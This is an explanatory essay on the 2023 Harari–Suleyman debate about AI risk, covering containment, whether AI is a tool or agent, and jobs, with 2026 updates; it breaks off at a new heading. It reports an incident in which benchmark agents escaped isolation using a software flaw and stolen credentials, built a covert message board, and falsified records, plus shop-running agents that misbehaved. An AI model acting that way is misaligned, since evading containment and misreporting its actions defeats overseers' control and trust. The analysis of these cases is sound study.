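# Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 debate on AI's threat to humanity

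## The debate, the speakers and the ideas they brought

On 11 September 2023 The Economist filmed a debate in London about the threat artificial intelligence (AI) poses to humanity. The speakers were Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian who wrote the bestseller *Sapiens*, and Mustafa Suleyman, a British entrepreneur who had co-founded two AI companies. Suleyman had published *The Coming Wave*, a book on the dangers of AI, days before. Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, moderated. The two men argued over whether AI would take control away from humans, what it would do to jobs and democracy, and whether anyone could contain it.

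The Economist released a short version on 14 September. The full version, about 46 minutes long, went up on Harari's YouTube channel three days later as *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). The language-learning site VoiceTube hosts captions without speaker labels, but the three speakers use one another's names often enough that there is rarely much doubt about who is talking.

Minton Beddoes began by asking Suleyman to describe the world in 2028. Suleyman forecast AI that could carry out long practical tasks largely by itself. She next asked about the benefits, then took the risks in rough "order of badness", from jobs to democracy and the weakening of the nation state. She then turned to remedies and the rivalry between the United States and China, and finally asked Suleyman why he carries on building something he warns people about. According to a viewer's timestamps under The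 Economist's video, the discussion of remedies began at 27 minutes, so roughly two-fifths of the debate was about what to do. No part of the debate was set aside for human extinction. Minton Beddoes mentioned it twice, first as the far end of her scale and later as a parlour game among people in the field, but moved on both times.

### The speakers and their interests

Suleyman dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, aiming to reproduce human intelligence in software. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman later became a Google vice-president working on AI products and policy. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which made a chatbot named Pi, and he was its chief executive when he debated Harari.

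Inflection built frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers commonly measure the scale of such a model by its training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it. According to *The Coming Wave*, the training compute of the best models grew by nine orders of magnitude in under ten years, from two petaFLOPs to ten billion. (One petaFLOP here is a million billion calculations.) Inflection, which Suleyman ran, was one of the few companies that could pay for training on that scale.

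Suleyman therefore had a book to sell and a commercial stake in AI going ahead, and in the public believing that a careful company could build it safely. He also sat on The Economist's board with Minton Beddoes, who disclosed this in her introduction and added that he pushed everyone in board meetings to go faster. These interests are a reason to discount his assurances more heavily than his warnings, though they don't make his arguments wrong. Near the end, he told Minton Beddoes that Pi was among the safest systems in the world and that no attempt to trick it into misbehaving worked, but he offered no evidence beyond his word.

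Harari taught history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He and his husband, Itzik Yahav, had founded Sapienship, a company that produces educational and entertainment content about global problems. He told Minton Beddoes that he did not use a smartphone very much. When she asked whether Suleyman's picture of 2028 was likely, he said that he did not come from the industry and could not judge, but that he would take it seriously. He then used it as the starting point for his argument.

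Many of Harari's warnings in the debate describe what would follow for politics and history if the technology does what Suleyman predicted in that exchange. Suleyman had a financial stake in that forecast. The two already knew each other's work, and Harari's endorsement of *The Coming Wave* appears at the front of the paperback.

Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024 as chief executive of its consumer AI division, Microsoft AI. He still held that post in November 2026, when Landymore (2026) reported on his views in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*. Harari remains a historian at the Hebrew University.

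### The argument of *The Coming Wave*

Suleyman wrote *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. Its argument starts from the claim that almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely, a process the book calls proliferation. Demand lowers the price, which increases demand further. The car is one example. Carl Benz had sold 1,709 vehicles by 1900. Henry Ford launched the Model T in 1908 and began building it on a moving assembly line five years later. Today there are some two billion combustion engines in the world.

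Inventors have little control over what their inventions lead to. In the chapter that the publisher later posted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025), Suleyman recalls that Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Gutenberg printed Bibles to make money, but his printing press helped bring about the Reformation.

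The second step applies the pattern to AI and to synthetic biology, the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones. Prices in both fields were falling fast. Sequencing a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022. Inflection could match the language performance of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with a system one twenty-fifth the size. Developers had also released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Suleyman and Minton Beddoes both used the looser term "open source". A developer cannot take such a model back from people who have copied it.

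Suleyman and Bhaskar add several reasons why restraint is unlikely. States compete with one another, companies expect enormous profits, and researchers build careers on publishing and want to make history. Societies also need new tools for problems such as climate change.

The book then moves from spread to catastrophe. It concedes that any single disaster, such as an engineered pandemic or a vast cyberattack, may be improbable, but warns about how many people will be able to cause one. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose each person with the means to release a dangerous pathogen has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. With a thousand such people, the yearly chance of at least one release is about 0.1%. If cheaper tools raise their number to a million, the chance rises to about 63%, even though nobody has become more malicious.

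The book offers less support for its view of how close the world is to that second case. Suleyman recounts a seminar where an unnamed professor said that a single person probably already had the capacity to kill a billion people. Others in the room objected that diseases that deadly must be hard to make, and that someone could surely lock down the databases or secure the equipment. Suleyman attributes their reaction to "pessimism aversion", an emotional refusal to face dark possibilities. He may be right, but that doesn't show that their factual objections were wrong.

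The fourth step is about how governments would respond. After an attack or a bad accident, frightened citizens would accept surveillance they would once have refused, and each further failure would justify more of it. To be sure of stopping one person with a laboratory in a garage, a state would have to watch almost everyone. The authors expect this to end in dystopia, and they note that about half of the world's billion CCTV cameras are already in China.

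They think giving up new technology would not solve the problem either. Companies and states would not agree to stop, and even if they did, ageing populations and strained resources would push societies into decline. That leaves a "narrow path" between catastrophe and dystopia, which narrows as the tools get cheaper and more powerful.

Keeping to that path requires containment, Suleyman's word for society's ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Mitcham and Fuchs, reviewing the book for *Issues in Science and Technology*, count among its distinctive contributions the idea that AI must be contained before anyone can manage it.

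The book's first chapter is nevertheless titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and its thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". The first title is a judgement about the evidence. Societies have rarely held back a useful general-purpose technology for long, and the exceptions are narrow, such as nuclear weapons, which are very complex and expensive to build, and the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out to protect the ozone layer. A later chapter adds the qualification that containment is not possible "in our current world". The second title is about the stakes. The book argues that because every alternative is intolerable, people have to change the world until containment becomes possible, and it closes with ten steps towards doing so.

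The qualification keeps the book from contradicting itself, but it doesn't show that containment is possible. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a US Air Force journal, complained that Suleyman undermines his own call to action by showing how badly past containment went. The complaint is partly fair. The historical record makes his warning persuasive but also counts against his solution, so he has to show through his ten steps why this time would differ. The steps rely heavily on governments, which the book describes as fragile and losing control. A reviewer for NDU Press, the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, asked in 2025 why Suleyman settles on the nation state at all. Suleyman writes that he would like nothing more than to be wrong about how hard containment is.

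### Harari's essay on language

Harari had made his own case in The Economist that April, in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system of human civilisation*. The Israeli news site Ynet also ran the essay, under the title *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. Harari focused on the danger of AI's new command of language and wrote almost nothing about pathogens or cheap weapons.

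Harari's premise is that human institutions consist of language. People created human rights by telling stories and writing laws; these rights are not in anyone's DNA. Money also depends on stories. More than 90% of it is just digital information, and it has value because the rest of us believe what bankers and finance ministers tell us about it. Harari has long held that such shared stories let strangers cooperate in large numbers, and in an interview with the IMF (2024) he called money the most successful story ever told. If institutions run on language as a computer runs on its operating system, then a machine that writes and argues better than the average person could influence all of them.

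The essay describes several routes by which this might happen. One is political argument online. A person who debates abortion with a bot is wasting her time because the bot has no opinion to change, and it can keep adjusting its messages until one of them changes her mind. Another is intimacy. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was struck that a man would risk a lucrative job for a chatbot, and he asked what else such attachments might lead people to do. A chatbot can influence people through these attachments even if it has no feelings itself. Harari also expected people to put all their questions to a single AI adviser, and so to stop reading newspapers or searching for themselves.

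In the longer term, he foresaw a culture that humans no longer create. The printing press and the radio only spread human ideas, whereas AI can compose new stories, laws and even scriptures. This is what he meant by the end of the human-dominated part of history.

The essay's evidence is uneven. Its point about arguing with bots is a good one, since the imbalance is real however clever the bot is. The Lemoine case shows one man moved by one chatbot, which is weak evidence about a whole population. According to the title, AI "has hacked" civilisation, but nearly every example in the text is about what could or might happen. AI that writes well would also gain power only if people kept believing what they read once they knew that a machine may have written it. Harari saw that they might stop, and regarded that as a disaster too. He wrote that democracy is a conversation and cannot survive if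 nobody knows whether they are talking to a person. By July he was warning that AI could destroy trust and with it all democracies, though dictatorships might cope, as Vanham and Gordon (2023) reported in *'Sapiens' author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust*.

Going into the September 2023 debate, Suleyman mainly feared that too many people would hold too much power, whereas Harari feared that the machines themselves would come to shape what people think and decide.

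### What they agreed on from the start

Both agreed that AI could bring great benefits. Suleyman spoke of better health, faster science and a capable assistant in everyone's pocket. Asked whether this appealed to him, Harari said "absolutely" and added that AI could help with health care, living standards and climate change. He worried partly because benefits this large tempt people to accept enormous risks, and he feared that they would not be worth it.

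They also agreed that the outcome was still open. Harari called Suleyman's forecast "the end of human history", but explained within minutes that he did not necessarily mean the destruction of humankind. According to VoiceTube's captions, he meant that control would pass from humans to a non-human intelligence. He later says that he does not think we are doomed, and that there would be no point in discussing the worst case if nobody could prevent it. He still took that case seriously, and in his endorsement of *The Coming Wave* he warns that the new technology may destroy us if we manage it badly. He thought people would remain in control for some years yet, perhaps five, perhaps thirty. Suleyman thought the technology's arrival was inevitable but that people could still steer its effects.

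Harari and Suleyman both wanted some regulation, as Minton Beddoes remarked. Harari's essay had already called for safety checks before AI is released, similar to those for new drugs, and for a rule that an AI must disclose that it is one. When Harari argued in the debate for a ban on bots that pose as people, Suleyman said he completely agreed.

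## Whether AI is a tool or an agent

Harari and Suleyman both argued from the forecast Suleyman gave in answer to Minton Beddoes's first question, and they largely agreed about how capable AI would soon be. But Suleyman saw AI as a tool whose abilities engineers choose, while Harari thought it might become an agent, something that can form goals and act on them.

### The forecast for 2028

Suleyman predicted that within five years the leading companies would train models over 1,000 times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He said that new abilities tend to emerge with every tenfold increase in compute, and he expected planning to be next. Models in 2028 would produce a sequence of actions over time, rather than generating text in one go like those of 2023. He called such a system an artificial capable intelligence (ACI), meaning AI that can complete complex practical tasks with little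 human help.

By "larger", Suleyman probably meant training compute rather than the number of parameters, since he went straight on to talk about compute. A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run of September 2026, three years after the debate, would use about 63 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. It estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, or about 24 times as many. At Suleyman's rate, the increase by then would have been only 13-fold, so the industry was ahead of his schedule, though GPT-4 was already six months old when he spoke. His rate implies about 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations by September 2026, and the full thousandfold increase would be about 2 × 10²⁸. Developers seldom publish such figures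 any more. Training compute has also become a poorer guide to ability, because a model can now improve its answers by computing for longer on each problem.

Suleyman also proposed a way to check his forecast about planning. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in written conversation. Suleyman thought that AI had arguably passed that test already, and that what mattered now was what a machine could do. In his modern Turing test, an AI receives $100,000 and has three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price, have the product shipped and collect the revenue. He thought it quite likely that by 2028 an ACI could do most of this by itself, including phoning people to negotiate and dealing with other AIs along the supply chain, but not all of it, because there were too many tricky steps.

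The version in *The Coming Wave* is harder to pass because the AI has to turn the $100,000 into $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. *The Coming Wave* also makes a more confident prediction, that an AI will do this with minor human help within a year and probably with none within three to five years. In the debate, Suleyman named no profit target and promised only that AI would do "the majority" of the task. An AI that sold its product at a loss could satisfy that version, and people could dispute whether it had done the majority of the work.

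### Models that ran a business

Two experiments of 2025 came fairly close to his test. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, email them orders, stock the machine and set prices. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, while a person who made one attempt finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and in its worst run it ended with less than the original $500. Failures often began with a small mistake, such as assuming that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't. In one run the model decided to close the business, and when the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

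Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop for about a month in the spring of 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small refrigerator and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over a messaging app, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. It found suppliers competently, but it also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let staff talk it into discounts, and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The shop lost money. In a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer models mostly stopped making losses.

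Neither experiment required the model to invent a product or have one made, so both were easier than Suleyman's test in that respect. The losses are evidence against the book's prediction of success within a year, but weaker evidence about 2028. In 2025 models could already do most of the separate steps, but they could not reliably keep a business going for weeks. The second phase of Project Vend suggests that their reliability was improving quickly, and Suleyman's forecast to Minton Beddoes now looks cautious.

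### Harari's argument and the alien fleet

Harari took as his premise Suleyman's forecast of a machine that would decide and invent independently, and on a scale beyond human capacity. He said that no earlier technology, from the stone knife to the nuclear bomb, could make decisions or, as he had already argued in his essay, produce ideas. The decision to bomb Hiroshima, for example, was President Truman's. Harari concluded that power was moving to a non-human intelligence, and that history would go on but "human-dominated history" would end.

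Harari stretched Suleyman's description of a system that carries out a long task somebody has set into a technology that makes decisions independently. He also gave too little support for the step from decisions to power, since a model that can make decisions still needs someone to connect it to a bank account or a weapon.

Later, when Minton Beddoes raised the rivalry between the United States and China, Harari compared AI to a fleet of spaceships that would arrive from another planet in five years, carrying highly intelligent beings who would take over the Earth. These beings might be nice, and they might cure cancer and solve climate change, but nobody could be sure. According to VoiceTube's captions, he said that humanity was already in this position, except that its aliens were coming from the laboratory.

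Suleyman called the comparison to an alien unhelpful. "An alien has, by default, agency," he said, whereas AI systems would be tools for narrow settings. Earlier he had argued that AI's abilities do not simply emerge from the models, and that engineers try to build in the abilities they want and constrain them. He thought it very important not to project intentions or agency onto the models.

Suleyman's own forecast makes this reply hard to accept as it stands. Minutes before he said that abilities do not just emerge, he had said that they tend to emerge with each tenfold increase in compute. The two statements can both be true if developers choose what to train for and then discover other abilities as well, but then the engineers have less control than his reply implies. An ACI that can study a market, design a product and negotiate with a factory by phone also does not work in a narrow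 setting.

Harari answered that even the potential for agency was frightening, because atom bombs and printing presses had never had it. He asked how anyone could stop something cleverer than themselves from developing agency, and thought it would be very difficult but not impossible. He was assuming that intelligence tends to bring goals with it, which isn't obvious. Chess programs outplay every human and haven't developed other goals. Harari himself had called intelligence overrated earlier in the debate.

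Minton Beddoes made a more modest argument than Harari's, and one that is harder to answer. She said there was no need to suppose, as he did, that AI would be cleverer than people, because in the past few years its makers had repeatedly failed to predict what it would do, including how soon it would win at the board game Go. Suleyman called this a very fair question and replied with policy, saying that society should treat autonomy and recursive self-improvement as high-risk. He could not easily dispute her facts, since he had recalled a little earlier that people said in 2019 that AI would never be creative and thought in 2021 that models could never show empathy. But her Go example concerns the speed of progress. Even a program that masters Go ten years early is doing what its makers intended, so the case for agency needs examples of AI doing things that nobody wanted.

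In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Suleyman (2026) recounts how a swarm of AI agents hacked into the servers of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The swarm had about 1,200 agents with a simple objective, to get the highest possible score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others, but they built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They combined a previously unknown software flaw with stolen credentials to reach the open internet, where they looked for information that would raise their scores. They also falsified records of what they had done.

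This incident helps to separate autonomy from agency, which the speakers conflated in 2023. A system has autonomy if it can carry out a long task without a person directing each step. An autopilot has some autonomy but no goals of its own. Agency in Harari's sense requires forming goals. People gave the agents in Suleyman's account their ultimate goal, but the agents chose the break-in and the cover-up as ways of reaching it. Any long task contains lesser goals like these, and the longer the task, the more of them the system has to choose. An ACI with $100,000 to invest would have to decide, for instance, how honest to be with its suppliers.

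Autonomy can lead an AI to do things that people did not ask for and would have forbidden, but it does not by itself make the AI an alien with purposes of its own. Most of what Harari feared about losing control requires only that kind of behavior.

### Finance that nobody understands

Harari's other example is stronger because it does not depend on AI being an agent. He took up Suleyman's idea of an AI that makes money, rather than the killer virus that people usually imagine. In his example, the AI understands finance better than most bankers and invents a new class of financial products. The mathematics is so complicated, and the data so vast, that no human can follow it. The products earn billions of dollars for a while and then bring down the world economy, and presidents and finance ministers have no idea what is happening.

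Harari pointed to the financial crisis of 2007–08 as a precedent. He said only a handful of mathematicians on Wall Street understood the credit products behind it, which is why nobody regulated them and almost nobody saw the crash coming. This is too simple, because Brooksley Born, who headed a US regulator, proposed looking at rules for privately traded derivatives in 1998, and Congress exempted most of them from regulation two years later. Complexity made that decision easier to defend, but it was a political choice. Governments could therefore also choose to ban any financial product that its seller cannot explain, whether a person or an AI invented it, though they would have to do so while the product was making people rich.

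In Harari's story, the AI could be an obedient tool. Its owners ask for profit and get it, but people lose control because they no longer understand what they own. Suleyman's assurance that AI has no agency by default would not remove this danger. Neither he nor Minton Beddoes addressed the example in 2023. She said it was easy to paint pictures that made you want to jump off a cliff, then returned to geopolitics.

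She did take it up three years later, when she interviewed Harari again for The Economist. In a Russian translation of the interview, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he develops the example at length. He argues that finance has always been a way of creating trust between strangers, and that its instruments have grown steadily more complicated. Very few people now understand the bond market. AI handles the mathematics easily, so people will let it make more and more financial decisions, and it will devise instruments far more complex than stocks and bonds. Humans will then be in the position of cows, he says, whose lives depend on cheque books and shares they cannot understand.

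Minton Beddoes asked whether people wouldn't just lose trust in such a system when it collapsed, as they had in 2008. Harari thought trust would instead move from humans to AI, and that this was already happening. He said many people who distrust bankers trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrencies, and many who distrust editors let an algorithm choose their news.

The news feed is a good example, because it selects what people see by methods they cannot inspect. Harari also essentially describes cryptocurrency as money that AI created, but this is a bad example, because human programmers wrote Bitcoin's rules and published them for anyone to read. People who trust Bitcoin are trusting fixed rules, which is almost the opposite of trusting a machine to make up new ones. Minton Beddoes's objection also still has some force, because people might keep using an AI's financial products while the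 products made money, then abandon them in a panic, as investors did in 2008.

Harari's position has otherwise changed little. In the debate he said that people would remain in control for perhaps five, ten or thirty more years. By August 2026 he had settled on ten if development continued to accelerate, although ИноСМИ's own summary says that humanity could lose control as early as 2028. He still denied that losing control was inevitable, and said it was irresponsible for Musk and others in the industry to talk as if it were when they had so much power over the outcome. In 2023 Suleyman had described AI's arrival as "an inevitable unfolding over multiple decades" to explain why he kept building it.

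Harari still sees AI as a newcomer in history rather than a human instrument. His book *Nexus* (2024) describes a world filling with AI agents that make decisions and generate ideas. At an event in San Francisco that October, he discussed whether history would remain the story of people or become that of "alien AI agents", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*. In October 2026 he applied the idea to politics, saying that fascism was not the worst that could happen because it "is still human", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

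### Suleyman's "silicon species"

Suleyman has moved further, at least in his choice of words. In *AI is turning into something totally new*, a TED talk he gave after joining Microsoft, he proposed that people think of AI as a new digital species. A species, like an alien, has agency by default, so his metaphor is open to the same objection he had made to Harari's.

In August 2025 Suleyman wrote about what he called seemingly conscious AI, meaning systems that convincingly appear to have inner experience. His main worry, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, was that people would believe the illusion so strongly that they would campaign for AI rights and even AI citizenship. He wanted developers to build AI that never claims to suffer or to wish to live independently of people. Fortune (2025) reported that he called the arrival of such systems "inevitable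 and unwelcome", and that the neuroscientist Anil Seth agreed that it was unwelcome but not that it was inevitable. Seth said that making AI seem conscious is a design choice, much the same point that Suleyman had made to Harari about agency in 2023.

In his September 2026 essay he goes further and says flatly that AIs are not conscious. He describes them as "internally hollow" systems with no innate preferences or underlying motivations, which pursue goals that humans set, and adds that "that is how they must remain" if humanity is to flourish. He had described the technology in similar terms in the debate. In the essay he is also telling developers to keep it that way, which he would hardly need to do if AI could not be built differently.

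Suleyman directs the essay at Anthropic, which trains its model Claude on a document called a constitution. The document says that the company is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally for their own sake, and that the possibility warrants caution. Suleyman first objects that this is circular. If Claude learned from its constitution to express uncertainty about its moral status, then its doing so is not evidence of anything. He is right about that, but the same reasoning applies to a model trained to deny having feelings, as he recommends, so its denials would not be evidence either.

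He also argues that consciousness probably evolved to keep living bodies alive, and that language models lack the biological basis for it because they have no bodies to maintain. He draws on Seth's work and concedes that the science is not settled. Given that concession, his argument supports the claim that AI is probably not conscious, which is weaker than the claim in the essay's opening sentence.

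Much of this concerns consciousness, which Harari had not raised in the debate. Something can form goals and act on them without feeling anything, and Harari's argument about power depends only on AI doing that. Suleyman argues that an AI which believes it may be conscious, and is entitled to certain freedoms, will be harder to control, perhaps impossible. He asks readers to imagine the agents in the hacking incident believing that humans had unfairly imprisoned them. His claim is plausible, but the incident can't show it, because those agents broke out to get a higher score on a test and needed no grievance. Training models to regard themselves as tools would therefore leave a large part of the control problem unsolved.

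Suleyman also has commercial reasons for taking this line. Microsoft competes with Anthropic and has invested in it. In June, Suleyman said he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic for its models (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*).

In an interview that week he warned of a "silicon species" that might compete with humans. The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026) reports that he had in mind an AI that sets its own goals, earns its own money and owns its own assets. He wanted AI to stay "subordinate", which is also the aim of the code of conduct Microsoft had just published. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, welcomed the debate but thought alarmist language from the industry risked scaring the public instead of informing it.

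Suleyman's modern Turing test comes close to the conditions in that warning. An AI that passes it earns money and makes most of its own decisions. A person still sets its goal and owns the proceeds, which keeps it from being a member of the new species. But those limits come from law and instructions, and the AI would have the same abilities without them. Suleyman once treated agency as something AI lacks by default. He now treats it as something companies could give AI but must not, which brings him much closer to Harari.

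He has also become less categorical about AI consciousness. 新浪网's *微软AI负责人警告：别让AI拥有自己的意识* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, quotes a 1 November post in which he demanded that anyone with evidence of consciousness in AI disclose it to the public immediately. He thus treats the question as one that evidence could settle. That same month, Landymore's headline described him as open to the idea that agents might deserve rights.

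Harari and Suleyman talked again in *On the Eve of Abundance*, a video that The Humanist Review published on 18 November 2026. Microsoft, Suleyman's employer, publishes the magazine. The magazine introduces the conversation by asking whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend. Harari had raised the second possibility in 2023 with his example of financial products, and it could happen whether AI is a tool or an agent.

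## How AI could disrupt jobs and democracy

Minton Beddoes began her list of risks with jobs. She asked whether AI would become better than humans at everything and destroy all jobs, but made clear that she doubted it. She said that she had trained as an economist, that nothing like that had ever happened before, and that the "lump of labor fallacy" really was a fallacy.

The lump of labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes over leaves less for people to do. When a machine makes something cheaper, buyers have money left to spend on other things, and somebody has to produce those. Suleyman had just said that a kilo of grain took 50 times as much labour a century ago as it does today. Most of the people tractors replaced, or their children, found work in factories and offices.

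This history shows that the total amount of work can grow, but not that people will always do it. A tractor couldn't work in an office, whereas the AI in Minton Beddoes's question would also be better than people at any new job that appeared. Economists reply that even a machine that is better at everything has limited time, so it makes sense to use it where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. But this only ensures that people can find something to do, and it may not pay enough to live on. If computing becomes very cheap, no employer will pay a person more than the machine would cost for the same work.

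### What Suleyman and Harari expected

Suleyman's intuition was that AI would not significantly threaten jobs over the next 10 to 20 years, because there would be plenty of demand. He found it very difficult even to speculate about the next 30 to 50 years, since AI had already acquired skills that people had expected to keep for themselves.

He also questioned whether jobs were worth defending for their own sake. Many people do exhausting work that gives them no sense of identity, he said, and "we did not create civilization so that we could have full employment", according to VoiceTube's captions. He said the task was to capture the value AI produces and redistribute it, using taxes to manage the transition. He added that the world needed such tools because population growth would "explode" over the next century. That forecast is wrong. The United Nations expects the population to grow by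 about a quarter, from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak in the 2080s, and Suleyman himself worries about ageing societies in his book.

Redistribution can replace a wage, but not the bargaining power that comes with a job. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argued in November 2026 that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). He would use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He reasoned that workers in a tight labour market have several offers and can demand better conditions. People who live on redistributed money would have no such leverage over the government.

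In February 2026 Suleyman went much further, telling the Financial Times that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, extended this to all white-collar work. By June he was saying that AI would automate mundane tasks in that time but not take over white-collar jobs, as Okemwa (2026) reported in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, called him the latest AI leader to retreat from such a prediction.

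The June statement is partly a fair clarification, because he had spoken of tasks in February and a job can survive the automation of many of its tasks. But mundane tasks cover much less than most of what a lawyer does. On 6 October he went further and cited a forecast by Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would take over only about 5% of human work in ten years, according to IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026).

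In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu had reached a similar figure, 4.6%, by multiplying the estimated share of tasks that AI could affect (about 20%) by the estimated share of those that companies could profitably automate within a decade (about 23%). The second estimate came from research on computer vision, and both predate AI agents that can work unsupervised for hours, so the true figure could easily be several times higher. Suleyman thus returned to roughly his 2023 position, but he relied on a calculation that takes little account of the systems he had predicted in that year's debate.

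Harari agreed in 2023 that a world without jobs was unlikely in the next few decades. He thought the danger lay in the transition, because some jobs would disappear before people could move into new ones. As a warning, he said that Hitler rose to power because of three years of 25% unemployment.

The figure is about right as an average. Official annual statistics put German unemployment at about 15% in 1930, 23% in 1931 and 30% in 1932. The causal claim is harder to defend, because unemployment in the United States also reached about 25% in 1933 and American democracy survived. In a 2008 study of German voting records, Gary King and colleagues found that the unemployed tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had work but were sinking into poverty. This suggests that a government could keep unemployment low as AI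 spreads and still face a revolt by people who have kept their jobs but lost income or status.

### The American labour market in late 2026

The United States is nowhere near Harari's scenario of 25% unemployment, which would put more than 40 million people out of work. Its unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, though that makes the economy look a little stronger than it was. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of 90,000, and that the rate fell only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation rather than AI.

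*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally dismiss well over 1.5 million people a month. The count leaves out posts that companies quietly stop filling. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since a struggling company may prefer to blame AI. Employers' explanations also change quickly. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but for only 1,265 in October.

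Goldman's model-based estimate of the net loss in affected industries was about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. The bank also estimates that construction connected with data centres employs 319,000 more people than its normal trend. Few graphic designers who are made redundant will get those jobs, which end when the buildings are finished.

A larger effect may be on jobs that companies never advertised. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005–19 trend had continued, Irwin and Brown report. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

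The size of this gap depends heavily on the baseline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives 2.3 million, using hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019, a decade of almost unbroken growth. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, estimates about 3 million for a somewhat different group of industries, and says even a cautious reading leaves 2 million.

None of these figures shows how many of the jobs are missing because of AI. The decline began within weeks of GPT-4's release, when hardly any company could have replaced its staff with AI, so something else must have started it. The Burning Glass researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. AI is a better explanation for why the decline has lasted. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries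 that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

Suleyman's forecast of no significant threat has so far held for most workers, though only three of the 10 to 20 years it covers have passed. In *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Goldman described AI's effects on jobs in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October saw them spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

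Even optimistic forecasts support Harari's point about the transition. The consultancy McKinsey expects the US economy to create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But in its report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the declining jobs pay badly, while most of the growing ones pay well and require credentials. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, which is a reason for some caution about its numbers.

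Displaced workers may also suffer for years. Goldman found that those aged 35 and over were hit hardest and took about five weeks longer to find work, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*.

Timing matters most for Harari's argument, because a society can absorb job losses over twenty years that would overwhelm it in two. Companies have usually saved automation layoffs for recessions. Goldman's Joseph Briggs therefore expects the worst of AI's effects to come in the next one, and thinks AI could displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If all of those workers lost their jobs at once and found no other work, unemployment would rise from November's rate to about 13%, before counting people put out of work by the recession itself. This extreme case is about half of Harari's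 25%, but it exceeds any unemployment rate Americans experienced after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Gains and losses in different countries

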